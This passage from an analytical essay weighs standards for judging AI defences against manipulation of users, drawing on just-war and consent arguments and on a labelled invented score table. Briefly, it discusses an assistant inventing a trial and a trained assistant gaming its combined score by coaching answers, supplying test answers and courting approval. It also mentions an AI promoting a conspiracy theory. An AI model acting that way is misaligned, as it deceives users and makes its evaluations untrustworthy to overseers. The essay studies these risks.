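The invented trial fails the first of these conditions, because the assistant could have cited real trials. Wilkinson's account is less convincing in the distrust case. Wilkinson considers people no longer manipulated if they dismiss everything they hear as lies, which would make the user who ignores the bank a success. The condition about methods is also too permissive for an assistant, since it could allow lying in response to a lie. Wilkinson warns that health promoters who manipulate risk losing people's trust. That loss would be more serious for an assistant, because a user who catches it lying once has good reason to ignore its next warning.

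### Whether overshoot is a benefit

If the assistant had cited the real trials, the remedy user might still have dropped to 5, which is 55 points below the 60 they would have held without the attack. That difference could be an overcorrection or a bonus, depending on which benefits may count in a defence's favour.

Hurka (2008), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, asks the same question about war. Ending a recession does not make a war easier to justify. But some aims, such as disarming an aggressor, can help to justify a war that has another just cause, even though they could not justify starting one on their own. They can even justify continuing the war after its original aim has been met. Hurka calls these *conditional* just causes.

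Correcting the user's old mistake about the remedy is a similar kind of aim. Few people want an assistant to interrupt them whenever they believe something false, but once it is explaining why the seller's evidence is bad, it would be strange for it to hide that the remedy doesn't work. Showing the user how the testimonials misled them, so that the same trick fails next time, is rather like disarming the aggressor. Even good advice about the user's diet doesn't fit that comparison, because it has nothing to do with the attack.

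The conditional aim can justify another sentence of honest explanation, but not lying to the user or badgering them for an hour. It also applies only when there is a mistake to correct. If the assistant left the carbon tax user more supportive of the tax than they would have been without the attack, the extra support would only reflect the assistant's politics.

What to do when the tests disagree can depend on whether the user consents. Bowen (2021), in *Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent*, imagines a victim whom an attacker will almost certainly paralyse. A rescuer can prevent this, but the rescue has a 5 per cent chance of leaving the victim without the use of an arm. The rescuer may presume consent if the victim is unconscious, but must not intervene if the victim competently refuses, even though the expected benefit outweighs the risk. Bowen argues that a victim who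 refuses keeps their right not to be exposed to the risk, and that the rescuer may no longer count the benefit to the victim as a reason to intervene.

Suppose a user has said, "Tell me when someone is lying to me, but leave my opinions about herbal medicine alone." The assistant then can't count a more accurate belief about the remedy as a benefit, so it goes too far if it deliberately moves the user's belief past where it was before the persuasion. The added accuracy does count as a benefit if the user has asked for help with medical facts. When users haven't stated a preference, an assistant can reasonably presume that they want to know about a deception, but not that they want it to improve their other opinions.

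A user who refuses help rules out only their own benefit as a reason to intervene. If a parent tells the assistant to leave their views on vaccines alone, the assistant may still give weight to the child's safety. The refusal also counts only if it is competent, which is doubtful if the attacker has just told the user to ignore their assistant.

Consent might even extend to manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away is supporting her own choice, but an honest way of doing so would still seem better. Similarly, if a gambler tells an assistant to say whatever it takes to stop them betting, that permission weakens the objection to lying, but the assistant should still try the truth first.

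### Four positions

The argument for *repair only* is that only the attack entitles the assistant to intervene uninvited, so that entitlement should end when the attack's effect does. Stopping there also limits the maker's influence. But the remedy user then stays at 60 and may go without medicine that works.

Others would put *the user's own judgment first*, because an assistant is like an adviser working for a client. In the carbon tax case, the user knows what the attacker did and still holds the view, and it is hard to see what would entitle an assistant to overrule them. But the attack may be why they still hold it, and an assistant with a single user can't compare groups to find out.

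Putting *accuracy first* is hard to argue against for drug doses. A useless remedy does the same damage whether an attacker recommended it or the user had always believed in it, and outsiders can check an assistant's facts far more easily than its guesses about what the user would have believed without the attack. But judging by accuracy alone would reward the invented trial and would not settle the carbon tax case.

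*Reasoning first* is the only one of the four positions under which the result in the distrust case is clearly a failure. It also protects people when the assistant is absent or wrong, but it is too slow to help while a fraudster is on the phone.

None of these arguments is the strongest in every case, because the most important consideration is sometimes how urgent the decision is, sometimes whether it has a right answer, and sometimes whose decision it is. That is a reason to look for a way to combine the standards.

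### Fixed orders and minimum thresholds

The simplest way to combine the standards is a *fixed order of priority*, in which a lower standard only breaks ties on a higher one. Suppose reasoning comes first, and researchers measure it by how much more strong arguments move people than weak ones. One assistant leaves this gap at 8.1 points but leaves 12 points of the attack's effect in place. Another leaves the gap at 8.0 points and removes the whole effect. The first assistant ranks higher because of a 0.1-point difference, which is absurd. Lazar rejects strict priorities in self-defence because they likewise let a trivial gain on one side outweigh an enormous loss on the other.

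*Minimum thresholds* prevent a good result on one standard from hiding a very bad one on another. They are useful for ruling out terrible defences, but the cutoffs can be arbitrary. With a 3-point limit, a residue of 2.9 points passes and one of 3.1 fails, although the difference hardly matters. Some thresholds are also incompatible. The remedy user can't be both within 3 points of 60 and within 10 points of the truth.

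Finally, a defence that meets all five standards can still fail a test by chance. If each test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting that its standard is met, and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance overall, each test would need about a 96 per cent chance, which takes a considerably larger study.

### A profile of separate scores

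Researchers can avoid these problems by reporting each result separately, in a *profile*, much as Smith and colleagues recommended for DISARM. The table below shows invented results for one assistant, before and after its maker trains it to maximise a combined score. The figures in brackets show how much of the attack's damage the assistant repaired, where 0 is the result with no defence and 100 is the result with no attack.

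| Measure | No attack | Attack, no defence | Assistant before training | Assistant after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose what the attacker wanted | 25% | 65% | 33% (80) | 25% (100) |
| Average credence in the claim | 40 | 54 | 43 (79) | 40 (100) |
| Endorsed their rating after full disclosure | 90% | 60% | 81% (70) | 90% (100) |
| Discernment (*d*′) on related claims | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 (75) | 1.5 (100) |
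| Extra effect of strong arguments over weak ones | 9 | 3 | 7.5 (75) | 3 (0) |
| **Combined score (average)** | | | **76** | **80** |

Before training, the assistant repairs 70 to 80 per cent of the damage on every measure. Training raises the combined score from 76 to 80, but afterwards users are no better at telling strong arguments from weak ones than people with no defence.

Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including shortcuts. The assistant might learn to tell users what to choose and to bring up the claim just before the survey. If it is switched on during the discernment test, it can supply the answers. It can also win users' approval by being pleasant, and approval is a poor sign of honest help. In the first conspiracy experiment, people said the AI promoting the theory gave them more new information than the AI arguing against it (6.15 versus 5.14 on a ten-point scale).

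Changing the formula doesn't remove the problem. The maker could multiply the five scores and take the fifth root, so that a zero on any measure gives a total of zero. The assistant before training would still score about 76, but one with 100 on the first four measures and 40 on reasoning would score 83. Any formula that lets gains on one measure offset losses on another allows the assistant to raise its total while getting worse on one of them.

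It is safer to publish the profile without a total and to keep some tests out of training. Outsiders should run those tests and change the questions regularly. This table leaves out the defence's side effect on people nobody attacked, but the profile should include it.

A profile makes Lazar's kind of comparison between two defences possible, though it doesn't settle which is better. Compared with the untrained assistant, the trained one stops another 8 in every 100 users from doing what the attacker wanted, but all of the recovery in users' reasoning is lost. That trade-off might be acceptable in a tool that only guards bank transfers, but it would be very bad in one that people consult about the news every day.

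### Letting the user choose in advance

Users could also choose the standard before any attack. Someone might ask their assistant to stop suspicious payments by any honest means, to correct their medical beliefs to match the best evidence, and only to undo the attack's effect on their political views. This settles much of the argument about overshoot, because the user has said which changes they would count as benefits. It also gives the assistant a stopping rule that the attacker did not influence.

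The choice can't settle everything. A user has no right to waive a child's protection, and choosing accuracy doesn't allow the assistant to invent trials. People will also fail to foresee some attacks. The user in the distrust example might have chosen repair only for politics, and the assistant would then have followed its instructions while the user stopped believing the bank.

Many people will probably never open the settings, so they will get the maker's default. A reasonable default would prioritise stopping the attacker when money or safety is at immediate risk, and accuracy on well-established facts. On questions of value, it would limit the assistant to repair. The assistant would use honest methods in every case. The maker should publish the default and tell users when the assistant is doing more than repair.
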